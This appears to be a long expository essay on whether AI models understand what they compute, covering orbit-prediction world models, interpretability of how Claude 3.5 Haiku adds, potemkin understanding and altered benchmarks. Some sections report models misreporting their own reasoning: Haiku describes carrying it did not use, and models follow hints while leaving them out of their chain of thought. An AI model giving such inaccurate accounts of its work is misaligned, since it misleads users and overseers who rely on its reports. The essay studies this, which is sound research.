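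The probe's success weakens the claim that the orbit network had learned nothing about forces. But its predictions were off by about 25% on average, and they do not show that the network used the force to predict orbits. The 2025 study also addressed a different question, what a network builds on when it learns something new. A student who understood gravity would still know that distance matters after practising on a single star.

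Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, did fine-tune on forces and found that small design changes help even if the network keeps its 7,000 steps. They gave positions relative to the star and trained the network to predict how its own activity would change as each planet moved. They scored the direction of the predicted forces from −1 to 1, where 1 is exactly right. The average score rose from 0.337 to 0.544, and it also improved when they doubled the star's mass without further training.

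A score of 0.544 is still low for such an easy question. The force always points at the star, so in these coordinates its direction is opposite to the planet's position. The result also comes from a single training run of each design.

### Whether prediction is to blame

Training a network to predict orbits does not reward it for finding forces if fitting ellipses works just as well. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, fitting ellipses worked better because fitting a curve to many points evens out their noise. The network found accurate forces only when the researchers withheld most of the data.

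The original simulations left out the pull of the planets on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. This made Newton's law even less necessary for predicting the orbits. Real planets disturb each other's orbits slightly, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune by using Newton's law to explain why Uranus was straying from its expected path. Representing forces might help a network trained on such disturbances, though the network might also find another shortcut.

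A network can learn some physics from prediction even when that physics is barely visible in its data. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained six video-generating models on simulated lamps hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake, and rewarded them only for reproducing the videos. A pendulum takes slightly longer over a wide swing than a narrow one, by a factor of about 1 + θ²/16, where θ is the largest angle in radians. A lamp released at 60 degrees therefore takes about 7% longer per swing than one released at 10 degrees.

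Five of the six models reproduced this effect when they received two seconds of earlier motion, although it made up less than 1% of the motion in the training videos. Only one reproduced it from a single still picture. Li and colleagues count a law as learned if the motion obeys it in new cases, whatever happens inside the model. By that standard, the orbit network had also learned its orbits. Nobody has tested whether the video models could use what they learned to predict forces.

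The training goal also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that training a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token, called *next-latent* training, produced more compact representations and better route planning on the taxi data. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several turns at once made networks treat routes to the same place more consistently. So the failures seem to depend on the data and design, but low prediction error alone doesn't guarantee that a network has avoided them.

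### What an ellipse leaves out

A network that predicted every orbit perfectly by fitting ellipses would have learned something real about orbits, since it could compute a planet's whole path from part of it. For one planet and one star, the ellipse is also exactly right.

A model that predicts orbits without Newton's law would still not provide answers to many of Woodward's questions about what would happen if things were different. For example, if a star suddenly lost half its mass, a planet in a circular orbit around it would escape and never return. The planet's speed v is given by v² = GM/r, where M is the star's mass and r is the orbit's radius, and the planet would escape if v² were 2GM/r. Halving M reduces the escape speed to the planet's current speed. An ellipse fitted to the planet's earlier positions would wrongly predict that it stays on the old circle.

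A defender of the ellipse network could say that it understands orbits and merely knows nothing about shrinking stars. Newton's law has limits too. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than the law predicts, and explaining the excess required Einstein's theory. But Newton's law covers far more altered cases than the ellipse does, which is a large difference if understanding comes in degrees. Liu and colleagues expect networks that use forces to do better in unfamiliar situations but have not tested this.

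### Models that can recite the law

General-purpose language models are trained on many texts about Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues tested three from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, with a number attached to ten of them, and asked for the other numbers. They did not tell the models that the numbers were the strength of the gravitational force.

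A person who guessed that the numbers were forces would need only one of them to calculate the others. The masses stay the same within a solar system, so the force varies only with the distance, r. In the published example, the number is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ at the point (−26.06, −7.01), where r² = 728.3. At the last point, (−20.28, −15.66), r² is 656.5, so the number should be 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ × 728.3/656.5 = 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

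Most of the three models' predictions over five solar systems were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from any of the models. Unlike the orbit network, these chatbots can state the law on request, but they apparently failed to recognise a case of it without the word "force". The test was small, and much stronger models have since replaced all three, so it is weak evidence about current models.

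## A model that adds correctly and misreports how

The chatbots that failed to recognise gravitational forces could still recite Newton's law. A model can also get an answer right and then describe a sound method that it did not use. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). Schools teach this method, and it gives 95, but the researchers had traced how the model produced its answer and found that it had used a different method.

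If a person gave this explanation, most listeners would accept that the answer was well founded. Whether they should accept the same explanation from the model depends on whether a justification has to be what produced the answer.

### Two paths to 95

The model computes the sum's rough size and its last digit at the same time. One path detects that one number is near 36 and the other near 60, and estimates a sum near 92. The other path detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so the sum must end in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together produce 95.

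This works whenever the estimate is off by less than 5, because only one number that close to it has the right last digit. An estimate of 89 would have led to the wrong answer, 85. The real process is more complicated, since each path only raises the scores of the answers that fit its result, and another path of medium precision contributes too.

Both paths rely on what the researchers call lookup table features. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that responds to something recognisable, in this case a combination such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. The network needs these for a mathematical reason. Whether a feature is active depends on adding a contribution from each number, u(a) + v(b), and checking whether the total is above zero. A single feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

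[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

so if both brackets on the left are above zero, at least one on the right must be too, and the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network therefore has to recognise particular combinations first and work out the sum from them in a later step.

To find the paths, the researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's inner layers using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. They plotted how each feature responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Then they worked backwards from the answer 95, calculating how strongly each active feature influenced later ones.

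The researchers tested the result on the original model by reversing the activity of chosen features. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 shut down the last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Reversing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit path. The exact wrong answers probably don't mean much. The 98 would fit 9 + 9 = 18, as if the model had used the 9 twice, but the same reasoning predicts 92 when the features for a number ending in 9 are suppressed, and the model answered 91.

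The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts with no plus sign. In one, an academic citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes count up from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model can therefore use the same piece of arithmetic in different settings, which is some evidence of understanding.

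### How wrong was the explanation?

Lindsey and colleagues also traced the conversation in which the model gave its explanation, and found that it had produced 95 there using the same features as for the bare sum. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and that it learned to add through a separate process during training, so nothing would make its explanation match its method.

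The explanation was partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9, and like many people it has memorised the sums of single digits. But the explanation left out the estimate and added a carrying step that the researchers did not find. Arguably, people who ask "How did you get that?" often want a reason to accept the answer, and the model gave a good one. However, it presented that reason as an account of what it had done ("carried the 1"), and that account was false.

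This conclusion depends on the tracing, which used a network that imitates the original imperfectly. The model might also have done some carrying that the researchers missed. Other studies of arithmetic in language models show how much the findings can depend on the method.

### Many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined four language models with 6 to 70 billion weights in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They found the parts that matter for arithmetic by copying internal activity from one problem into another and seeing how the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, these parts accounted for 96% of the model's arithmetic performance, and about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for most of that performance.

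Each of these neurons seemed to follow a simple rule. In the problem 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Another might respond to an even first number. No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. Suppose one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results from 155 to 165. Only the correct answer, 158, satisfies all three.

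The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and fell less on other problems. The remaining rules still favoured the right answer, so accuracy did not collapse. The researchers call the models' method a "bag of heuristics", and conclude that the models neither memorise every answer nor follow a general algorithm.

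The problems the model got wrong had slightly more rules that applied to them than the problems it got right, but those rules gave the right answer less support. The researchers had expected that the model might make mistakes where it had too few rules. The bag of rules developed differently from the circular method in the small network that learned modular addition. In saved versions of one model, the rules built up gradually, and the researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method.

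### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models of 6 to 8 billion weights represent each number from 0 to 99 by its position on a straight line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line and a circle together make a helix, like a spiral staircase. A number's height on the helix gives its size, and its angle gives its place in the cycle. The model can then add by adding angles, as the small network does. The angles for 36 + 59 are as follows:

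| Circle repeats every | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | What the total indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, the same as 0° | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The last two digits are 95 |

As in the small network, the extra circles help separate close answers. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the largest circle, but 36° apart on the one that repeats every 10.

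To check that the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J, the model they studied most closely, a problem with one number changed, then replaced its activity for that number with its activity for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 8.34. Substituting only the fitted helix, which takes nine terms to describe, raised the score by 7.21, while substituting a nine-term curve without circles raised it by 3.09. Removing the helix from the model's activity did about as much harm as removing everything about the number.

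The researchers could not isolate the method's central step, which combines the two helices. The helix also described the model's activity less completely in some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5. The researchers accept that adding angles may be "one method of an ensemble".

### Do these accounts conflict?

The two accounts differ mostly because they describe the same system at different levels. The choice of models doesn't fully explain the difference, since both studies included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how numbers are stored, and Nikankin and colleagues describe what single neurons do with them. A neuron that responds to one direction on the circle that repeats every 10 will be active for sums ending in a certain digit, so it will look like a rule about last digits. A neuron that responds to height on the helix will look like a rule about size. The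 two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku fit either description.

Researchers still disagree about how fully circles explain the way models add. Nikankin and colleagues think circles are only part of a larger collection of rules, and the Anthropic researchers found features for sums that begin with a certain digit, which circles do not describe well. They also disagree about whether such a system amounts to an algorithm. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), which studies a related task, points out that a model can contain both heuristics and exact computation.

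One way to decide would be to try longer numbers, because the school method works at any length and a rule about results between 150 and 180 does not. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) did something similar, using a formula for how accuracy should fall as a task gets longer. Two models followed the formula when adding, but Google's Gemini Pro made errors erratically. When the instructions made it work digit by digit in a set way, its errors followed the formula too. It may have been switching methods depending on the length of the numbers, though the evidence is indirect.

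Dalton (2026) raises a more basic objection in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*. Carrying is essential to column addition, yet most studies of how models add avoid problems that involve it. None has found an internal representation that researchers can alter so that both the digits and the carry change correctly. Dalton therefore asks whether the mechanisms found so far are how models add or are incidental to it.

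Dalton studied Olmo-3, a model with 7 billion weights. Using simple probes, Dalton could tell whether a digit was being carried into each column, but changing that information had little reliable effect. In 36 + 52, for example, making the model act as if a 1 had been carried into the tens column should change its answer from 88 to 98. On 64 pairs of such problems, the most successful method produced the expected answer 12.5% of the time in the fully trained model, and another method never did. The model contains information about carrying, but nobody has shown that it uses this information to add. The same could be true of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

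### The reasons an answer rests on

Philosophers distinguish having good reasons for a belief from holding the belief for those reasons. Suppose two jurors hear strong evidence that a defendant is guilty. The first is convinced by the evidence. The second could recite it, but he believes the defendant is guilty because he dislikes the defendant's accent, and he would have believed it without the evidence. Most philosophers would say that the second juror has a justification available but that his belief is still unjustified, because it fails the basing requirement, which says that a justified belief must rest on its justification.

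The obvious reading of "rests on" is causal, so that a belief rests on whatever produces or sustains it. The philosopher Keith Lehrer objected with the story of a lawyer who believes, because of tarot cards, that his client did not commit a murder. The lawyer then finds in the evidence a complicated but sound argument for his client's innocence. The crime is so horrible that the argument alone would never have persuaded him, and only the cards sustain his belief. Lehrer thought the lawyer still knows his client is innocent, because he sees that the argument proves it. Many philosophers disagree and think the lawyer is merely lucky that the cards match the evidence.

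On the causal view, the carrying argument does not justify the model's answer, because the answer did not come from it. On Lehrer's view it might, if the model could recognise that the argument is sound. Producing the argument is weak evidence of this ability, because the model could have copied the argument's form from thousands of school exercises.

But the answer does rest on two intermediate results, "the sum is near 92" and "the sum ends in 5", which together are a good reason to answer 95 if the estimate is close enough. If justification requires only a reliable process, the answer is justified as long as the model reliably adds numbers of this size. If it requires reasons that the answerer can give, the answer probably isn't justified, because the model did not give these. The model resembles the chicken-sexer, who is reliable but can't give any reasons, except that the model gives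 reasons that it didn't use.

### People who misreport their reasons

It would be unfair to hold this against the model if people do the same. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often cannot say what caused their own judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them.

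Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an older experiment by Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Maier brushed against one of the cords, as if by accident, and set it swinging. Many people then quickly thought of turning a cord into a pendulum, but most did not mention the hint when they explained how they got the idea.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in these situations infer a plausible cause of their judgements from general beliefs about what influences people, much as an outsider would, rather than observing the actual cause. Lindsey and colleagues explained the model's reply in a similar way, saying that the model produced the usual account of how someone adds.

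If a false report were enough to make an answer unjustified, much human judgement would be unjustified too. The basing requirement avoids this result because it concerns what a judgement rests on, not what people say about it. The shoppers' judgement rested on the position of the stockings, which has nothing to do with their quality, so it was poorly founded however they explained it. The model's answer rested on facts about the size and last digit of the sum, which do bear on whether 95 is right. Like the model, Maier's subjects had a good solution and a mistaken account of how they reached it.

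The comparison is limited because Claude 3.5 Haiku had written only the answer, whereas people who add on paper can usually say whether they carried a 1, since they wrote it down.

### Steps written before the answer

Most leading models write out reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and they call it faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer.

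A common test is to add a hint to the question, such as a remark that suggests one of the options, and see whether the model mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises results from such tests, including one that Chen and colleagues ran in 2025. Models frequently followed the hint but left it out of their reasoning, like the people who used Maier's swinging cord.

It is hard to measure how often this happens. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one grading method classified 69.7% of responses as acknowledging the hints used, while another classified 82.6% of the same responses that way. The gap was widest for hints that invite a model to agree with someone's opinion. In a rougher keyword count, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93% of its working but in none of its final answers, so reading only the answers would suggest that it always concealed the hint.

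Another way to test faithfulness is to find out when a model settles on its answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1 in *Reasoning Theater*. They stopped each model partway through its reasoning and tried to predict its final answer in three ways: using a probe on its internal activity, making it answer immediately, and having a separate language model judge whether the text so far indicated an answer.

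On a broad test of fairly easy questions, the probe could often identify the final answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. In effect, the answer was already settled while the text still read as if the models were working it out. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80%, with similar accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, the probe was much less accurate at first and improved as the text went on, and stopping early cut the text by only up to 30%.

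Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the probe's and the reader's accuracy changed with each step, where 0 means they changed together. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS the contrast was weaker, at 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its reasoning on hard questions may also have been for show. Written changes of mind occurred mostly in responses where the probe also detected a large shift, which suggests that they were real.

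These results support the reply that a model's answer depends on its written steps when the problem is too hard to solve without them. For example, models could combine the two facts about the invented characters Russ and Hay only by writing down the middle step. Such an answer meets the basing requirement, which the explanation of 36 + 59 did not.

Dalton's experiments on addition support the same conclusion. The fully trained version of Olmo-3 was 6.2 percentage points more accurate when it wrote out its steps. Versions from earlier in training also benefited more from its written reasoning than from their own. Blocking the fully trained model's access to a written statement about carrying changed its later predictions more than blocking its access to random statements. The written statements about carrying therefore clearly mattered, although altering the information about carrying inside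 the network had been unreliable.

Even so, a step can affect the answer without doing what it seems to. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* mentions a proposal by Levy and colleagues that a chain of thought is best seen as where a model stores the state of its computation, not as a message to a reader. Another of Dalton's results is also a reason for caution, because the version from the middle stage of training was about as sensitive to statements about carrying as the final one, but gained much less accuracy from writing them.

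### Concepts, facts and principles

If models can add by one method and describe another, we can't learn much about what they understand by asking them. Beckmann and Queloz instead look for understanding in the models' internal workings. They argue that understanding consists in grasping connections, and they describe three tiers of understanding.

In the first tier, conceptual understanding, a model connects the many ways one thing can appear. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input is its name, a description in another language or a picture. The feature's strongest activity occurs only for that bridge. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum activity and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

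This experiment matters because Beckmann and Queloz count a feature as representing the bridge only if it affects what the model does in a way that helps explain the model's success. They add that training selects features for being useful, which gives features something like a function, so they can be wrong. For example, a feature for the bridge is misfiring if it is active when the topic is the model's own body.

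The second tier, understanding of the state of the world, connects concepts into facts. Some of these facts are fixed in the weights, such as the link between Marie Curie and physics. Others change as the model processes its input, and the main evidence for these is Othello-GPT. Beckmann and Queloz cite the success of simple probes and interventions on Othello-GPT in answer to a sceptic who could object that a climate model also contains jet streams, in the sense that someone could find them in its output, yet nobody thinks it understands them. Beckmann and Queloz also found that the patterns for neighbouring squares lie next to each other and roughly reproduce the grid, though they have not shown that the network uses this arrangement.

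In the third tier, principled understanding, a model finds a rule that connects many facts. The small network that learned modular addition is their clearest example. A simpler mechanism, which they regard as a step towards this tier, completes repeated patterns in language models. If "Jordan" followed "Michael" earlier in a text, one part of the network marks "Jordan" as the word that came after "Michael". When "Michael" appears again, another part finds the marked word and copies it. This works for any pair of words, including nonsense, so the network has learned a procedure rather than a fact about Michael Jordan.

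Critics such as Mitchell reply that language models only combine procedures they have already learned, and struggle to find a new principle when a problem calls for one. Beckmann and Queloz accept this as a limit of the models they reviewed. They relate it to psychologists' distinction between crystallised intelligence, which applies what a person has learned, and fluid intelligence, which solves new kinds of problem. They think a learned procedure can still amount to crystallised understanding.

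### Principles alongside shortcuts

Beckmann and Queloz describe the mechanisms in a language model as a "motley mix". A model has room for a great many mechanisms, and training does little to remove the poor ones. General methods, rough rules and memorised passages therefore run side by side and together produce its output. Beckmann and Queloz do not conclude that language models understand in the way people do.

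Merullo and colleagues measured how much small changes to different weights raise a model's average error over many texts. The error rises substantially when the weights serve many tasks, but hardly at all when they store one passage. Removing the weights that store single passages suppressed the model's ability to recite text and answer factual questions from memory, but left most of its logical reasoning intact.

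A shortcut can also override a general method. Researchers have found a mechanism in models that correctly follows the form of a logical argument, but an argument's content still affects whether models accept it. If all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, it follows that some apples are institutions. Models accept this less readily than an equally valid argument that all apples are fruits. Beckmann and Queloz argue that a long run of correct answers therefore doesn't earn a model the trust it would earn a person, since the answers don't show which mechanism will produce the next one.

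Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people also rely on shortcuts, but they think people, unlike models, can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler explanation that covers more. Nisbett and Wilson's findings weaken this contrast, since the shoppers could hardly override an influence they denied. The contrast holds better for science, where people check one another's reasoning over many years.

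The evidence for the first tier also depends on tools that researchers still dispute. The usual method of extracting features can pick up statistical accidents, and one study that Beckmann and Queloz cite found seemingly interpretable features in networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. Changing a feature and observing the effect is a partial safeguard, but researchers have done this for only a small share of the millions of features they have extracted.

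The third tier faces a different objection. A pocket calculator adds by a compact, general procedure, and few people would say it understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz can reply that the network discovered its procedure, whereas engineers designed the calculator's. But then understanding would depend on the system's history as well as its mechanism.

It is also unclear how to classify the mechanism behind 36 + 59. Beckmann and Queloz cite studies of ordinary addition both as evidence that large models contain principled methods and as an example of a mixture of tricks. Each description partly fits. The rule that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5 holds for numbers of any length, like the entries in Levesque's Book B. But Book B also has a rule for carrying, while the model relies on an estimate that has to be accurate to within 5 however large the numbers become.

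## Passing an exam without the concept it tests

Teachers can't trace how a student adds 36 and 59, as researchers can with a language model, so they set a few questions and judge from the answers what each student understands. This usually works because people's mistakes follow patterns. For example, many children learning fractions add the tops and the bottoms separately and get ⅖ for ½ + ⅓. One sum is often enough to expose this mistake, because a child who makes it once will probably make it again.

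AI companies give language models many of the exams that people take, and a high score is often treated as evidence of understanding. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the score is much weaker evidence if a model's mistakes follow different patterns from a person's. A model has potemkin understanding of a concept if it correctly answers the questions that would show understanding in a person, but still gets the concept wrong. The term comes from Potemkin villages, which were elaborate fronts with nothing behind them.

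### Why a few questions are enough for people

Mancoridis and colleagues treat a concept as a rule for sorting examples. Let X be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as its definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that gives each x in X the value 1 if x is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it is not. Only one interpretation, f*, is correct. The set Fₕ contains every interpretation that people have, including the mistaken ones.

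A keystone is a minimal set of questions S for which the following holds:

if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

In other words, anyone who answers all of S correctly must have the right interpretation.

A haiku is a poem with three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Suppose people misunderstand this in only two ways. Some think the pattern is 5-8-5, and others accept any poem with three lines. A machine that accepts only 5-7-5 and 4-6-4 would be making a mistake that no person makes.

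| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 4-6-4 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person who expects 5-8-5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person who accepts any three lines | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Machine | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only people with the correct interpretation reject the 5-8-5 poem, so that poem is a keystone by itself. The machine also rejects the poem and therefore passes this one-question exam, but it is wrong about the 4-6-4 poem.

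The exam works for people because Fₕ is small. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to label 20 poems as haiku or not. Five correct answers still leave 2¹⁵ = 32,768 of them, so a five-question exam can single out the right one only if people never hold most of the others. If Fₗ is the set of interpretations that language models can have, the exam is a valid test for them when Fₗ = Fₕ. (Strictly, it is enough if Fₗ contains nothing that is not in Fₕ.)

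A model that gets 95% of a random sample of exam questions right should still get about 95% of similar questions right. But its score is doubtful evidence that it can do everything else a person with the same score could do.

### Defining a concept and using it

The argument does not show that models' mistakes differ from people's, so Mancoridis and colleagues tested this on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They chose 32 concepts: 12 from literature, such as the haiku, 9 from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They used the definition as the keystone, since people who can define a haiku clearly can normally recognise one. They gave the models three tasks: to say whether an example fitted the concept, to write an example under constraints, and to edit an example so that it did or did not fit.

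In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem in that scheme with a word that didn't rhyme. When the researchers asked about the result, it recognised that the words didn't rhyme.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. These are the failure rates on the three tasks when the definition was correct:

| Task | Reported rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
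|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to get the first figure, so that 1 would mean chance, because someone guessing on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time. The models were actually wrong about 28% of the time when classifying, less often than on the other two tasks.

A definition alone may be too easy an exam, so the researchers also simulated longer ones, in which a model had to give the definition and classify several examples correctly. Passing these made a model only modestly more likely to get ten further examples all right. But ten in a row is a demanding standard, since a model that is right 95% of the time would meet it only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

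A model that gets a concept wrong might have a consistent misunderstanding, like the person who expects 5-8-5, or it might have no stable idea of the concept. To find out, the researchers asked nine models to write examples and non-examples of each concept. They then showed each model its own examples in a new conversation and asked whether they fitted the concept. Overall, the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time, a rate again doubled to give a score of 0.22.

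GPT-4o had the highest rate, at 0.64. Two models that reason in writing before they answer had much lower rates, 0.03 for o3-mini and 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1. Yet DeepSeek-R1 had a failure rate of 0.47 when classifying the researchers' examples. Either its misunderstandings were mostly consistent, which would make them more like a person's, or it wrote easy examples for itself.

The last test needed no human graders. When a model correctly answered a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, it had to write five related questions and answer them, then write a subtly wrong version of each answer. The same model then graded all the answers without being told which ones had been made wrong. About 31% of the grades were mistaken. The reported score of 0.62 is double that rate.

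Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkins, because the test misses cases where a model grades its own wrong answer as right. They also count it as a misunderstanding when a model grades a right answer as wrong, as in their published example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It answered "third cousins", which is right because the two share great-great-grandparents, but then graded this answer as incorrect.

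### How much do these failures show?

The study's biggest gap is that nobody gave the same tasks to people who could define the concepts. Mancoridis and colleagues list some mistakes that they think no such person would make, but some of the tasks would be hard for anyone. For example, one game-theory task asked for a 3 × 3 payoff table with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse. Many students who can define the term would get this wrong. Similarly, few people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet can write one in correct metre.

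The results varied widely by subject. Gemini 2.0 failed every time it had to generate a game-theory example, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never failed to generate an example of a psychological bias. If the models had only learned to recite definitions, we would not expect such large differences between subjects.

The classifying task is fairer because it requires only recognition. Even there, the models did worst on psychological biases, where the right answer was the majority opinion of three psychologists about a Reddit post. DeepSeek-R1's doubled error rate was 0.82 on these posts, compared with 0.18 on game theory, where mathematics determines the answers. Some of the errors may therefore be disagreements about debatable cases.

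Self-grading is also a doubtful measure of understanding, because a model may overlook a subtle error just as an author overlooks a misprint. In the example about cousins, the wrong grade could have come from a single miscount along the family tree rather than confusion about what a cousin is.

Newer models have since replaced all of these. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) looks for a similar gap between stating a rule and using it, in imagined worlds with altered physics. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had five attempts to work out the world's rules and then rewrite them in a form that could be applied. Only 6 of the 15 attempts passed every part of the test.

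Each model failed in a different way. Claude's two failures are the most like potemkins, because it stated the rules correctly and then dropped or distorted one when rewriting them. GPT-5.5 got the rules themselves right in all five attempts, but failed three times because its set of rules was repetitive or badly connected. Gemini mostly had trouble working out the rules. With so few attempts, the differences between the models may not be reliable, but the gap between stating and using a rule evidently still existed in mid-2026.

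### Questions the model may have seen before

A model can also pass an exam because the questions were in its training data. If it has memorised the answers to 30% of an exam and can work out 60% of the rest, it will score 30 + 0.6 × 70 = 72%, and nobody can tell from the score which answers it remembered. Researchers can search the training data for the questions if a company gives them access, but reworded copies and translations are easy to miss.

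Researchers therefore change the questions. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, into templates so they could change the names and numbers while keeping the reasoning the same. The resulting benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, has 50 versions of each problem. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the original problems, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

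The models had much more trouble when a problem contained an added clause that sounded relevant but wasn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell by about 65 percentage points for the worst-affected model and by 17.5 for o1-preview, which was OpenAI's strongest reasoning model at the time.

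Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied that many of the smaller drops in the first test could be due to chance, and that the new versions contained larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder. The effect of the irrelevant clauses is harder to explain away, but such clauses also mislead people. Around 1980, French researchers told schoolchildren that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship and asked how old the captain was. Most of the children combined the numbers and gave an age. They could add, but they had learned to use every number in a school problem.

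In a 2025 study, Suhana Bedi and colleagues altered multiple-choice questions from medical exams by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. A clinician checked which of the new questions still made sense, leaving 68. A model that had reasoned its way to the original answer should choose the new option because that answer was missing, while a model that had learned to pick whichever option usually goes with the symptoms would tend to pick a wrong one.

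All six models did worse on the new questions. DeepSeek-R1 lost 8.8 percentage points and o3-mini lost 16.2, while the four models without built-in reasoning lost between 26 and 38. However, the new questions are also harder. A doctor who is fairly sure of a diagnosis can pick it from a list, but choosing "None of the other answers" requires being confident that every listed option is wrong. Without a group of doctors who answered both versions, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from this added difficulty.

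### Slips and gaps

The strongest models of late 2026 do much better on altered questions, though not perfectly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and three variants of each with changes to names, order or layout. The researchers tested 18 models several times on every version. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time, but their average score fell to 85.8% when a question counted only if the model answered all four versions correctly four times each. The weakest model in a published comparison of 12 scored 18.6%.

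These numbers help distinguish slips from gaps. A slip is an occasional failure to apply something the model can usually apply, and a gap is something the model lacks. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get 16 answers in a row right about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The top models did so about 86% of the time, so their errors must be concentrated in certain questions. This suggests many of the errors are not random slips.

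Even when errors are concentrated, they may have little to do with understanding. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with these than with text. A model that can't see the steam in a picture will miscount the mugs every time, however well it understands counting.

The best evidence that a model lacks a concept is an error that follows from a particular wrong rule and persists across repeated attempts and equivalent questions. Subtracting the small kiwis when asked for the total is a good example if the model also subtracts irrelevant numbers in other problems. If a hint or a second attempt removes the error, the model probably had the concept but failed to apply it.

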